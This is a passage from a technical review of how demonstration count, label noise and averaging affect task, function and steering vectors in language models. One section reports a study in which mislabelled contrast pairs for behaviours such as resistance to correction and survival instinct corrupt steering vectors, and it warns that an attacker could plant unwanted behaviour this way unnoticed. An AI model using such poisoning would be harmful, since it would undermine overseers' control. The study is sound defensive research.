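Few studies have varied the number of demonstrations per prompt (K) during extraction and then measured accuracy after injecting the resulting vector. In DeepSeek-Coder, averaged task vectors worked better than individual ones and became more accurate as K rose, but the result was different for images.

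Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, extracted function vectors from OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models with about four billion parameters that read images and text. The model sees a picture of several objects and has to name the one that is, for example, to the left of a given object. The researchers built the vectors from prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations and injected them into queries without demonstrations. Accuracy was about the same with two and four, and in some cases slightly lower with eight. The detailed results cover only two relations, "below" and "left of".

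Fu and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to use a longer context. Another likely reason is that the models gain little from extra demonstrations even in ordinary prompting. On the same kind of images, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 4.8% with no demonstrations, 8.7% with one and 9.7% with four. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 19.5%, 25.3% and 26.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first demonstration, so there was little more for a vector to capture.

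However, much better vectors exist. Fu and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the extracted vectors on 1,000 training images, without changing the model. On pictures of objects missing from the training images, Qwen3-VL then reached 72.2%, compared with 23.3% for the original vectors and 21.3% for demonstrations in the prompt. The "ideal" vector in the decomposition is therefore only the limit of what the model computes from its demonstrations, and can be far from the best vector for the task. When accuracy stops rising with K, the extraction may have reached that limit, and more examples won't help.

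A large number of prompts can also reuse a small set of examples. For photographs of actions such as carrying and riding, Fu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts per relation, each with four demonstrations and a query. The training set had only 925 labelled pairs across all five relations, so each pair appeared about 27 times on average.

The context vector is the clearest case of raising N alone, since each demonstration has its own prompt and K is always one. Li and colleagues found that ordinary prompting peaked at around five demonstrations, apparently per class, while context vectors could use hundreds or thousands without losing accuracy. This seems to conflict with the table above, where vectors from very short prompts have a large bias that averaging can't remove. Calibration may explain the difference, since it could make up for a vector that is too short. A larger set also gives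 the calibration more training data and makes the average less noisy. The result supports using many examples with the whole method, but it doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of training.

### Sweeps that don't isolate the number

Brumley and colleagues varied the number of pairs used to make each in-context vector, but they reported only the best vector for each task, so the relation between the number of pairs and accuracy is unknown. They also found that vectors made from the same number of pairs and applied at the same strength could have vastly different effects, depending on the pairs. One number may therefore score best in a sweep just because the pairs drawn for it happened to work well. If five set sizes were equally good and accuracy varied between draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the five would still be expected to score almost 12 points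 above the average.

The function vector experiments kept to 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each. In preliminary tests, varying the number of shuffled prompts used to rank the attention heads had no significant effect on performance, so the usual 25 per task may be enough for that step.

A hundred prompts were apparently not enough for every task. When Brumley and colleagues used function vectors to detoxify sentences with the pretrained Llama 2 (7B), the share of acceptable outputs averaged 40.5%, compared with 67.2% without a vector, and had a spread of 33.1 points across random seeds. For changing a sentence's sentiment with the chat version of the model, the spread was only 1.6 points. It isn't clear how much of the variation in detoxification came from the demonstrations. No small group of heads had a strong effect on that task, so the selected heads may have carried little information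 about it, in which case using more prompts would not fix the problem.

Dong and colleagues report results for zero to four demonstrations, but these were in the prompt that received the task vector. They always extracted the vector from ten. The table gives accuracy (%) on Llama 13B, first without the vector and then with it:

| Demonstrations in the receiving prompt | Linguistic tasks | Tasks that mix both directions |
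|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 / 85.2 | 8.3 / 50.7 |
| 1 | 56.2 / 89.1 | 44.8 / 60.4 |
| 2 | 76.8 / 90.1 | 56.5 / 62.4 |
| 3 | 84.0 / 92.3 | 62.2 / 66.5 |
| 4 | 88.9 / 92.8 | 67.2 / 70.4 |

On the linguistic tasks, the vector's benefit shrinks from 73 points to 4 as the prompt includes more demonstrations. On the mixed tasks, putting two demonstrations in the prompt works better (56.5%) than using a vector extracted from ten (50.7%). This fits the earlier argument that a single vector can't represent both directions. If that argument is right, extracting the vector from 20 or 50 demonstrations would not help much.

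Dong and colleagues also tried using more prompts without averaging them. They extracted a separate vector for each arrow in the receiving prompt, so a prompt with four demonstrations received five vectors, made from 50 demonstrations in total. This took five times as many extraction prompts as using one vector, but raised average accuracy over all tasks only from 84.7% to 85.6%.

### Up to 100 demonstrations of an order relation

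Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) used the longest extraction prompts in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*. They showed models pairs of numbers where one is smaller than the other, or where one divides the other, and asked about new pairs. They extracted task vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 demonstrations and plotted them with t-SNE. The vectors formed fairly separate groups for each number of demonstrations up to about 30, and the groups increasingly overlapped for longer prompts. Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stops gaining information.

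Their explanation is a theorem about the rank of a matrix, meaning the number of independent directions it acts on. In a simplified account of attention, each demonstration adds a matrix of rank one to the model's weights. If the model's vectors have $d$ dimensions, the sum of these matrices can't exceed rank $d$, so demonstrations after the first $d$ add no new direction. But the theorem can't account for the overlap in the plots, because Llama 3 (8B) has vectors with 4,096 dimensions and the prompts had at most 100 demonstrations.

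The overlap is expected if the bias keeps falling as 1/K. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, going from 10 to 20 demonstrations moves the average vector by $1/11 - 1/21$, or 4.3% of the distance from the default to the ideal, while going from 95 to 100 moves it only 0.05%. Neighbouring groups would therefore overlap at high K even if every new demonstration were as informative as the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues also used only one set of demonstrations for each K, with ten queries, so the spread within a group reflects the queries and doesn't measure the effect of choosing different demonstrations.

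In ordinary prompting, accuracy also levelled off in most cases. On divisibility, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved sharply up to about 40 demonstrations and then stayed flat. On "less than", several open models gained nothing from longer prompts or got slightly worse. The curves may look flatter than they should, because the accuracy formula appears to average over all prompts up to a given length, and a running average changes slowly even when the newest results differ.

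### Why accuracy levels off before the vector does

A vector can keep moving towards its limit indefinitely, but injection accuracy changes only when a query's top answer changes. In an invented task, the vector's strength is $10K/(K+1)$, which follows the rate in the theorem. The right answers to four test queries come first only at strengths of at least 4, 6, 7 and 12, respectively.

| K | Strength of the vector | Correct answers |
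|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3 of 4 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3 of 4 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 3 of 4 |

After three demonstrations, accuracy stays at 75%, although the remaining bias falls from 2.5 to 0.1. The fourth query still fails because it needs more than the limit of 10. Real queries of this kind might involve a capital the model doesn't know, or a task that needs two different operations.

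The TDNV can improve without affecting accuracy for the same reason. Once the tasks are far enough apart for the model to distinguish them, halving the spread within each one doesn't change the top answer. Kwon and colleagues' divergence compares whole distributions, so it could still reflect such changes. Their importance depends on how the vector is used. A vector that barely produces the right answer may fail with another template or at a lower strength, so a larger K could be worthwhile even after accuracy on the original test has levelled off.

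### Estimating both errors for a given task

One can estimate both errors without knowing the ideal vector. For the random variation, one can split the N prompts into two halves and average each half. If $D$ is the squared distance between the two averages, the variance of the full average is about $D/4$, provided the prompts are independent. Prompts drawn from a small pool are not quite independent, and both halves will share the pool's peculiarities.

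This test can't detect the bias, because both halves have the same number of demonstrations per prompt. For that, one can double K and measure how far the average vector moves. If the bias falls as 1/K, doubling K removes half of it:

$$\mu(K) - \mu(2K) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big]$$

If the average vector moved by 0.5 between 10 and 20 demonstrations, its bias would be about 1 at 10 and 0.5 at 20. Both averages need enough prompts to keep random variation small compared with the move. If the bias is much larger than the random variation, the next step should be longer prompts. If the variation is larger, more prompts are the safer choice, because they reduce variation from both the demonstrations and the queries.

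## What happens when some labels are wrong?

Adding demonstrations or prompts only helps if the labels show the intended task. In real data, some labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes or because a language model wrote the examples. Errors are random if they follow no rule, as when a few cities are mixed up in a list of capitals. They are systematic if they follow another rule, as when the list includes "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul", which give the largest city instead of the capital.

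### The dispute over ordinary prompting

In 2022, correct labels briefly seemed not to matter much. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often lowered scores more. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly, and using inputs from unrelated text lowered them by 3–16 points in most set-ups.

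With two possible labels, about eight of the 16 random labels will be right by chance. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In classification it lost almost ten points, but still did better than with no demonstrations. This is stronger evidence than the result for random labels because, in a two-label task, labels that are always wrong follow the opposite rule perfectly. A model that learned its rule from the prompt would therefore get most answers wrong.

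Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many data sets hid large differences between them. They fitted a line to accuracy $y$ against the share of correct labels $s$, and called the slope the sensitivity:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Across 17 classification data sets, a 10-point fall in the share of correct labels lowered accuracy by about 3 points, a sensitivity of about 0.3. For individual data sets, the sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a hate speech data set, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones.

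The disagreement comes partly from the methods. Min and colleagues got many of their classification results with the "channel" method, which computes the probability of the input given each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method, which computes the probability of each label given the input. They also found that sensitivity below 0.1 mostly occurred on tasks where the models did poorly even with correct labels. Including such tasks lowers the average sensitivity, because a model that learns nothing from the labels can't do much worse when they are wrong.

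To measure how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels, Yoo and colleagues also proposed a ratio:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the accuracy gain from correct labels over random labels, divided by the gain from correctly labelled demonstrations over no demonstrations. If accuracy is 90% with correct labels, 60% with random labels and 50% with no demonstrations, the ratio is (90 − 60)/(90 − 50) = 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit depends on the labels being correct.

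### Label space, format and discrimination

Demonstrations can improve accuracy without teaching the model which input has which label. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, split the improvement into three parts. The label-space part comes from answers that move into the set of permitted labels, for example when a model stops answering "neutral" in a task that allows only "positive" and "negative". The format part comes from answers that had the right meaning but a wording that the scoring script did not recognise. Discrimination is the improvement among answers that were already in the right space and format. For M test queries, it is

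$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers made right}) - (\text{right answers made wrong})}{M}$$

Long and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on nine classification data sets, with five demonstrations per prompt. Label space and format accounted for most of the improvement. Discrimination was small and unstable, and on every data set it was negative for at least one model. When the researchers made every demonstration label wrong, discrimination fell sharply, but just as many answers moved into the right label space and format as with correct labels.

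This split can explain both results from 2022. Wrong labels mainly damage discrimination, so how much they reduce performance depends on how much discrimination contributed to it. A model that can already classify film reviews may need demonstrations only to show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". If the demonstrations have to define what the labels mean, wrong labels should reduce performance much more.

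The explanation doesn't exactly fit Min and colleagues' experiments. They made the model choose among the permitted labels, so even without demonstrations it could not answer outside the label space or in the wrong format. The demonstrations may still have corrected a preference for certain label words, but Long and colleagues' measure would count that correction as discrimination.

Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, found a similar pattern in models that take audio input. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal on prompts with up to eight demonstrations and no written instructions, and shuffled the demonstrations' labels. Both models followed the output format as often as they did with the correct labels. Their accuracy hardly changed at recognising emotions, a task with four labels. At recognising the speaker's gender, only Qwen2.5-Omni became less accurate,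 and only with more demonstrations. Both models got noticeably worse at transcribing speech.

Piao and colleagues attribute the difference to the open-ended answers in transcription, where a few labels can't show all the possible outputs. But shuffling also makes more labels wrong in transcription. When the task is to label gender and the two genders are equally common, half the shuffled labels are still right, whereas a shuffled transcript is almost always wrong. Naming capitals and translating words are more like transcription in both respects, so the small losses in classification are a poor guide to how much label noise the usual function-vector tasks can tolerate.

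### The task representation with up to 40% wrong pairs

Jiang and colleagues varied the share of wrong pairs in DeepSeek-Coder's prompts, which had 15 demonstrations by default, and measured the effect on accuracy and hidden states. Accuracy was largely unaffected up to about 40% wrong pairs, or six out of 15, and then fell rapidly. TDNV, their ratio of the spread of hidden states within tasks to the distance between tasks, rose in all layers as they added errors. Its lowest value across the layers stayed below 1 as long as fewer than 40% of the pairs were wrong. With 100% wrong pairs, TDNV no longer followed its usual U shape across the layers.

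Jiang and colleagues infer that the model tolerates noise as long as the variance within each task is smaller than the squared distance between tasks. The inference is plausible, but tasks don't necessarily become hard to tell apart when the ratio of variance to squared distance reaches 1. The variance adds up the spread in thousands of dimensions, while only the spread along the line between two task means makes those tasks harder to tell apart. Suppose two means are 10 apart and each task has a variance of 100, so the ratio is 1. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation along that line would be only 0.16, and the tasks would hardly overlap. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the overlap could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

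A lack of information also can't explain the decline after 40%. With nine wrong pairs out of 15, six still follow the intended rule. If the wrong labels are random letters, a rival rule such as "give the next letter" will match only about 0.35 of a pair on average (9/26). An ideal learner would still choose the intended rule, so the failure probably comes from how the model combines its demonstrations. But if the errors were systematic and all nine wrong pairs followed the same rival rule, choosing that rule would be reasonable because it would have more support than the intended one.

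This experiment measured accuracy under ordinary prompting. A task vector copied from a prompt with 40% wrong pairs might do worse than the prompt itself, because the query that receives it has no demonstrations to show the label space and format. Averaging vectors from many such prompts might compensate for this. There seems to be no published measurement of injection accuracy at different noise levels for either task vectors or function vectors.

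### Labels as text and labels as targets

Li and colleagues paired each input with a random label from the task, averaged the activations as usual, and injected the resulting context vector. It worked almost as well as one from correct pairs. Removing the template words or scrambling the words of each demonstration reduced performance more than randomizing the labels did.

A simple decomposition shows how this could happen. Suppose the activation for input $x$ and label $y$ is the sum of a part that depends on the input, a part that depends on the label, and a part that depends on how they match:

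$$a(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)$$

Shuffling the labels leaves the averages of $f$ and $g$ unchanged, because the inputs and labels are the same as before, so only the average of $h$ can change. If $h$ is small, the context vector will be almost the same and will mainly represent what the inputs, labels and template look like. Each demonstration is also in its own run, so the model can't detect a wrong label by comparing it with the other demonstrations. The labels in this test were drawn at random rather than strictly shuffled, so their frequencies and the average of $g$ could also shift a little.

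The result was very different when Li and colleagues used random labels for calibration, the step that fits the strengths with which the vector and the query's own activations are blended. This undermined the whole method. Extraction uses a label only as text, but calibration uses it as the target of the fit:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, v, c)$$

Here $v$ is the context vector and $c$ is the set of fitted coefficients. If two labels are equally common and unrelated to the inputs, the best general solution is to give each a probability of 0.5 for every input. Fitting therefore favors coefficients that either make the model ignore the query or happen to suit the few examples in the set.

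Partly wrong labels may do much less harm than completely random ones. If 30% of the labels in a two-label task are flipped at random, the best general solution gives the right label a probability of 0.7, so the top answer is still correct. But with only five examples per class, calibration could easily fit the errors instead. The experiment used only completely random labels, so it doesn't show how much noise it takes for calibration to start failing.

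*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a milder failure in a classifier trained to decide how strongly to steer for each input. Heavy noise in the training activations made the classifier predict strengths of around 0.5 for every input, which was close to ordinary steering at half strength. The experiment did not change any labels. Systematic label errors could be worse because they could teach the classifier to steer the wrong inputs.

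Other methods also use labels as targets, though less obviously. Hendel and colleagues choose the layer for a task vector by measuring the vector's accuracy on a labelled development set. Todd and colleagues keep an extraction prompt only if the model's top answer matches the query's label. If that label is wrong, the filter discards a prompt that the model answered correctly. Random label errors would mostly remove usable prompts, but systematic errors could do more harm, because the filter would keep prompts that led the model to follow the wrong rule.

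### Shuffled labels as a control

Wrong labels can also be useful. To find the heads that carry task information, Todd and colleagues needed prompts that lacked it but otherwise resembled normal ones. Shuffling the labels changes only which label goes with which input, and keeps the template, the prompt length and the kinds of inputs and outputs. If inserting a head's normal output into a run on a shuffled prompt makes the right answer more probable, the head probably carries information about the pairing. If the baseline were bare queries instead, a head that carried only the format or the label space might also get a high score.

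Shuffled prompts still contain some information about the task, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt with "France → Tokyo" and "Japan → Cairo" still shows that each country should be followed by a capital, and a model that has learned the correct capitals may infer the task. A random shuffle of ten labels also leaves, on average, one in its original place.

With shuffled demonstrations, the models kept between a third and a half of the benefit of demonstrations, even though these tasks have many possible answers. The test included only queries that the model answered correctly with normal demonstrations, so accuracy with correct labels counts as 100%. GPT-J's accuracy was 39.1% with shuffled demonstrations and 5.5% with none, which gives a GLER of (100 − 39.1)/(100 − 5.5), or about 0.64. For Llama 2 (70B), the accuracies were 52.3% and 8.2%, which gives a GLER of about 0.52.

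Shuffled prompts can therefore make a vector look more complete than it is. Adding the average hidden state raised GPT-J's accuracy to 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only to 9.5% on bare queries. The average hidden state evidently carries useful information about how inputs pair with answers, but it works well only when the prompt also shows what answers should look like. The function vector depends less on the prompt, since it also worked on most bare queries.

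### Why shuffling fails for numerical regression

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* that shuffling the labels is a poor control when the task is to infer a numerical function. They used small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on examples of one type of function, such as $y = w^\top x$ with new weights $w$ in every prompt. A model trained on these linear functions learns to fit a linear function to the examples by estimating $w$, and it still produces an estimate when the labels are shuffled.

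Take the rule $y = 3x$ and the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9). One shuffle gives (1, 6), (2, 9) and (3, 3). No line through the origin fits these points, but least squares still gives a slope:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{6 + 18 + 9}{1 + 4 + 9} \approx 2.36$$

For an input of 4, a model that works this way would answer 9.4 instead of 12. The shuffled prompt gives the model wrong information about the task, whereas the control is supposed to give it none. If a vector then fails to restore the right answer, it may lack the task information or be unable to override the wrong estimate.

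Saglam and colleagues block learning in another way, by using prompts longer than any in the model's training, so that the later positions have untrained position codes. They then test whether a vector can restore accuracy at those positions. Function vectors and in-context vectors could not restore it. This control also has a weakness, because untrained positions may disrupt other computations that the vector relies on. Saglam and colleagues still use shuffled labels for language tasks.

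Regression also seems less tolerant of noisy labels in general. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that adding random noise to 10 of 39 labels (26%) made predictions much worse, wherever the noisy examples were in the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder tolerated 40% noisy labels in letter tasks. Scoring may be one reason for the difference, because any shift in the estimated weights increases the regression error, while a letter answer is marked wrong only when another letter becomes the top answer.

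### Random and systematic errors in a weighted sum

If demonstrations combine by addition, the two kinds of error should affect a vector differently. Suppose all demonstrations have equal weight, each correct one contributes a vector $t$ of length 1 in the direction of the task, and 30% are wrong. The average is

$$v = 0.7\,t + 0.3\,\bar e$$

where $\bar e$ is the average contribution of the wrong demonstrations. If the errors are random and point in unrelated directions, they cancel in a large sample. The vector becomes $0.7\,t$, which has the right direction but only 70% of its full strength.

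Now suppose that all the wrong demonstrations follow one other rule and contribute $u$, a vector of length 1 at right angles to $t$. These contributions don't cancel, and the cosine similarity with the intended task is

$$\cos(v, t) = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.92$$

The table shows what averaging does when each prompt has ten demonstrations, three of them wrong, and all the random errors point in different directions:

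| Number of prompts | Cosine with random errors | Cosine with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.919 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.919 |

Adding more prompts removes random errors but not systematic ones. Random errors cancel only if the new prompts contain different errors. If every prompt draws on the same 20 pairs, six of them wrong, the cosine can't rise above about 0.985, because the same six errors recur.

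A user who can adjust the injection strength can correct the shortened vector by multiplying it by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Scaling up the tilted vector doesn't correct it, because that also strengthens the unwanted rule. The example is too pessimistic in treating the wrong label as useless, because "France → Tokyo" still shows that the answer is a capital, so it probably contributes something to the task direction.

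It is less certain that wrong demonstrations would get the same weight as correct ones. Wang and colleagues tested their additive account on prompts with ambiguous examples, not on prompts with wrong labels. They propose that attention might reduce the weight of unhelpful demonstrations and that the sum might average out the remaining noise. This would help explain the findings of Min and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues call such links "suggestive".

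Systematic errors could receive more attention than ambiguous examples, or even more than correct ones, because function-vector heads attend more to demonstrations that clearly identify a task. The ambiguous example "let → let" is compatible with the past-tense task, whereas "make → making" contradicts it and clearly identifies another task. If each wrong demonstration had twice the weight of a correct one, the cosine in the example would fall from 0.92 to 0.76.

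### Mislabelled pairs in behavioural steering

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues ran the most direct test of wrong labels in steering vectors in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026). They used question sets for six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. To make a vector for each behaviour, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer across 800 pairs and subtracted one average from the other. They tested the vectors on 200 other questions in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

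Unlike the demonstrations in a function-vector prompt, these answers are all in separate runs, so the model can't give less weight to one that conflicts with the others. That makes the effect of errors easy to predict. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the correct averages for answers with and without the behaviour. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs has its labels swapped, the difference becomes

$$[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-] - [(1-\varepsilon)\mu_- + \varepsilon\mu_+] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

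Each swapped pair does double damage, since it takes away a correct contribution and adds an opposite one. At 50% the vector vanishes, and beyond that it points the wrong way. Random text in place of both answers should add nothing to the difference on average, so the vector shrinks only by the factor $1 - \varepsilon$. Pairs for another behaviour add that behaviour's direction. With 30% bad pairs, and equally long vectors for the two behaviours, the formulas give:

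| What replaces 30% of the pairs | Length along the intended direction | Cosine with the intended direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The same pairs with labels swapped | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Another behaviour, at right angles | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The last two rows use similarities that Anderson and colleagues found between real behaviours.

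The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text and swapped labels mostly shortened the vector, and swapped labels shortened it much more. Pairs for another behaviour also changed its direction. Steering mostly worked well with 10–20% bad pairs. Random text usually had little effect even at 40%, but swapping more than 20% of the labels clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. Anderson and colleagues kept the steering strength fixed at the value chosen for the clean vector. They note that adjusting it could make swapped labels almost harmless, which must assume that fewer than half the labels are wrong.

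Systematic errors could also introduce a second behaviour. In Llama 3.2 (3B), mixing pairs for resisting correction into the data for cooperating with other AIs weakened the cooperation and made the model more resistant to correction. In the two larger models, the same mixture weakened cooperation without increasing resistance to correction. When the two mixed behaviours were similar, the intended one sometimes became stronger, but the vector still pushed the model towards the other too.

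Using ten times as many pairs reduced variation between runs but did not remove the damage. An average that gives less weight to points far from the centre worked better. With swapped labels, it nearly restored the clean vector's performance, except when 40% of the pairs were wrong. When the two behaviours were similar, however, it sometimes discounted the correct examples and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour. Several other robust averages had almost no effect.

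Ordinary tests might not reveal that a vector is corrupted. Corrupted vectors barely changed the model's score on a short general-knowledge test, and at moderate levels of corruption they still steered the intended behaviour. Anderson and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit the data could therefore add an unwanted behaviour without anyone noticing.

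## What does averaging over prompts remove, and what does it leave in?

Systematic label errors survive averaging because every prompt contains them. The same applies to anything else the extraction prompts have in common, such as the template, the demonstration pool and how often each label appears. To see why, write the vector from extraction prompt $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$v_i = t + s + e_i$$

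Here $t$ represents the task, $s$ is everything else that the prompts share, and $e_i$ varies independently from prompt to prompt, with a mean of zero. The average over N prompts is

$$\bar v = t + s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

If each $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the last term has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so it shrinks as $N$ grows. The shared part $s$, which includes the bias from having few demonstrations in each prompt, stays the same size.

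Suppose $t$ has length 3, $s$ has length 4 and is at right angles to $t$, and $e_i$ has a variance of 100 spread over many dimensions. The table shows how close the average gets to the task direction, and how similar two averages are if they come from separate sets of N prompts:

| N | Cosine with the task direction | Cosine between two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
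| 100 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.996 |

With 100 prompts, the two averages are almost identical, but neither can ever get closer to the task direction than 0.60. Agreement between repeated extractions therefore shows that N is large enough, but not that the vector contains only the task.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) includes a test of this kind for 1,036 concepts, such as warmth versus coldness. Its vectors come from contrasting stories, which the researchers split into two halves, each with 500 stories for each end of the scale. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so chance differences between stories can't account for the differences between concepts. But if all the stories about warmth had the same writing style, both halves would share it and the test would not detect it.

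### The floor set by a finite pool

When the demonstrations come from a finite pool, adding prompts brings the average closer to the mean of that pool, which may differ from the mean of all possible examples. Suppose demonstrations contribute equally and additively, and each contribution has variance $\sigma^2$. If the pool is a random sample of M examples and each prompt uses K different ones, the variance of the average is

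$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

The first term is the error of the pool itself, and no number of prompts reduces it. The second comes from drawing different examples for each prompt, and it disappears as N grows. With $\sigma^2 = 100$ and ten demonstrations per prompt, the formula gives:

| Examples in the pool | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
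|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.05 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

When prompts are drawn from 20 examples, going from ten prompts to an unlimited number lowers the variance only from 5.5 to 5. Drawing ten prompts from 200 examples gives a much lower variance.

The floor exists only if the pool is a sample of something larger. A pool of all 26 letters fully covers a letter task, and a list of capitals can be nearly complete, but any set of film reviews is a sample. Examples from a single source may also resemble each other, which adds a floor that a larger pool can't lower. For instance, *Causality ≠ Invariance* used about 1,000 pairs written by GPT-4o for two of its seven tasks. If the contributions of such pairs had a correlation of 0.02, the variance in the example above couldn't fall below 2.

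To estimate the floor, one can split the pool in two, extract a vector from each half using many prompts, and divide the squared distance between the vectors by four. With a pool of 20 examples, each half has ten, so each vector has a variance of 10. The squared distance is then about 20, and a quarter of that is 5, as in the table. Splitting only the prompts, as in the earlier test for random variation, would not detect this floor.

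Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly a different kind of steering vector converges as more pairs are averaged. These vectors are computed from contrast pairs in Llama 2-Chat (7B). Like those of Anderson and colleagues, they are the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun compared a reference vector from 500 pairs with vectors from smaller random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

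Since the subsets and the reference share a pool, these figures describe convergence to the pool's own mean. The difference is probably small for a pool this large. If $r$ is the variance of a single pair's difference divided by the squared length of the true mean, the expected cosine between a subset of $n$ pairs and its pool of M is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/M}{1 + r/n}}$$

A behaviour that just reaches 0.95 with 150 of the 500 pairs has an $r$ of about 24. The mean of those 150 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.93 with the mean of an unlimited supply of similar pairs. The overlap between the sample and the pool would matter far more with a pool of 20.

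### Averaged and individual vectors

Averaging seems to remove something harmful, since averaged task vectors worked better than individual ones in DeepSeek-Coder. Jiang and colleagues had not assumed this would happen. They describe the mean as taken over different queries as well as different demonstrations, so averaging could also have blurred the task.

The likely explanation is that a single task vector contains traces of the query it was extracted with, which don't help with a new query and may push the model towards the old answer. Averaging over different queries cancels these traces. If every extraction prompt had the same query, as in Jiang and colleagues' letter tasks, the traces would be part of $s$ and remain in the mean.

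Some of the shared part is unrelated to the demonstrations. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) note that a language model's activations have a large offset in a consistent direction, whatever the text. They derive an equation much like the one above, with this offset as the shared part, and remove the offset by subtracting the model's average activation on a sample of general text.

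They show what the offset can hide by averaging GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looking up which words each average most resembled. The top five words were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the general average, the fantasy vector was closest to words like "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector to words like "victorious".

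Jorgensen and colleagues also applied the subtraction to averaged hidden states from in-context learning prompts, which Todd and colleagues had used as a baseline. At layer 15 of GPT-J, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the improvement coming from naming capitals and translating into French. The subtraction didn't help at some other layers, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help, so the offset is probably only part of the explanation. Function vectors were more accurate, reaching 57.5% on the same tasks at layer 9.

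### Using a vector in another template

General text can reveal an offset common to all text, but it can't reveal what a particular template adds. One way to look for a template's influence is to use the vector in a different template. Todd and colleagues did this with 20 templates that had other prefixes and separators. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy (%) on six tasks, first without the function vector and then with it:

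| Prompt that receives the vector | Original template | 20 other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 5.5 / 57.5 | 6.2 / 40.0 |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 39.1 / 90.8 | 32.3 / 76.2 |

Todd and colleagues consider the vectors robust, and they clearly still work in other templates. But in them the benefit for bare queries falls by about a third, from 52 points to 34. When the prompt includes shuffled demonstrations, the benefit falls only from 52 points to 44. Part of the loss on bare queries may therefore come from the lack of any example of the answer's format, which even wrongly labelled demonstrations can provide.

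Results also varied more in the other templates. On bare queries, the standard deviation was 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 in the original template. The 1.7 measures variation between random seeds, while the 16.7 probably also includes differences between templates, so the two may not be comparable.

Function vectors even work in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J followed the words "can be understood as a synonym for" with the antonym within five tokens 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without it.

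All these tests kept the vector the same and changed only the prompt that received it. They show how well a vector extracted with one template transfers to others, but not how much the vector would change if it were extracted with another template.

### Changing the template at extraction

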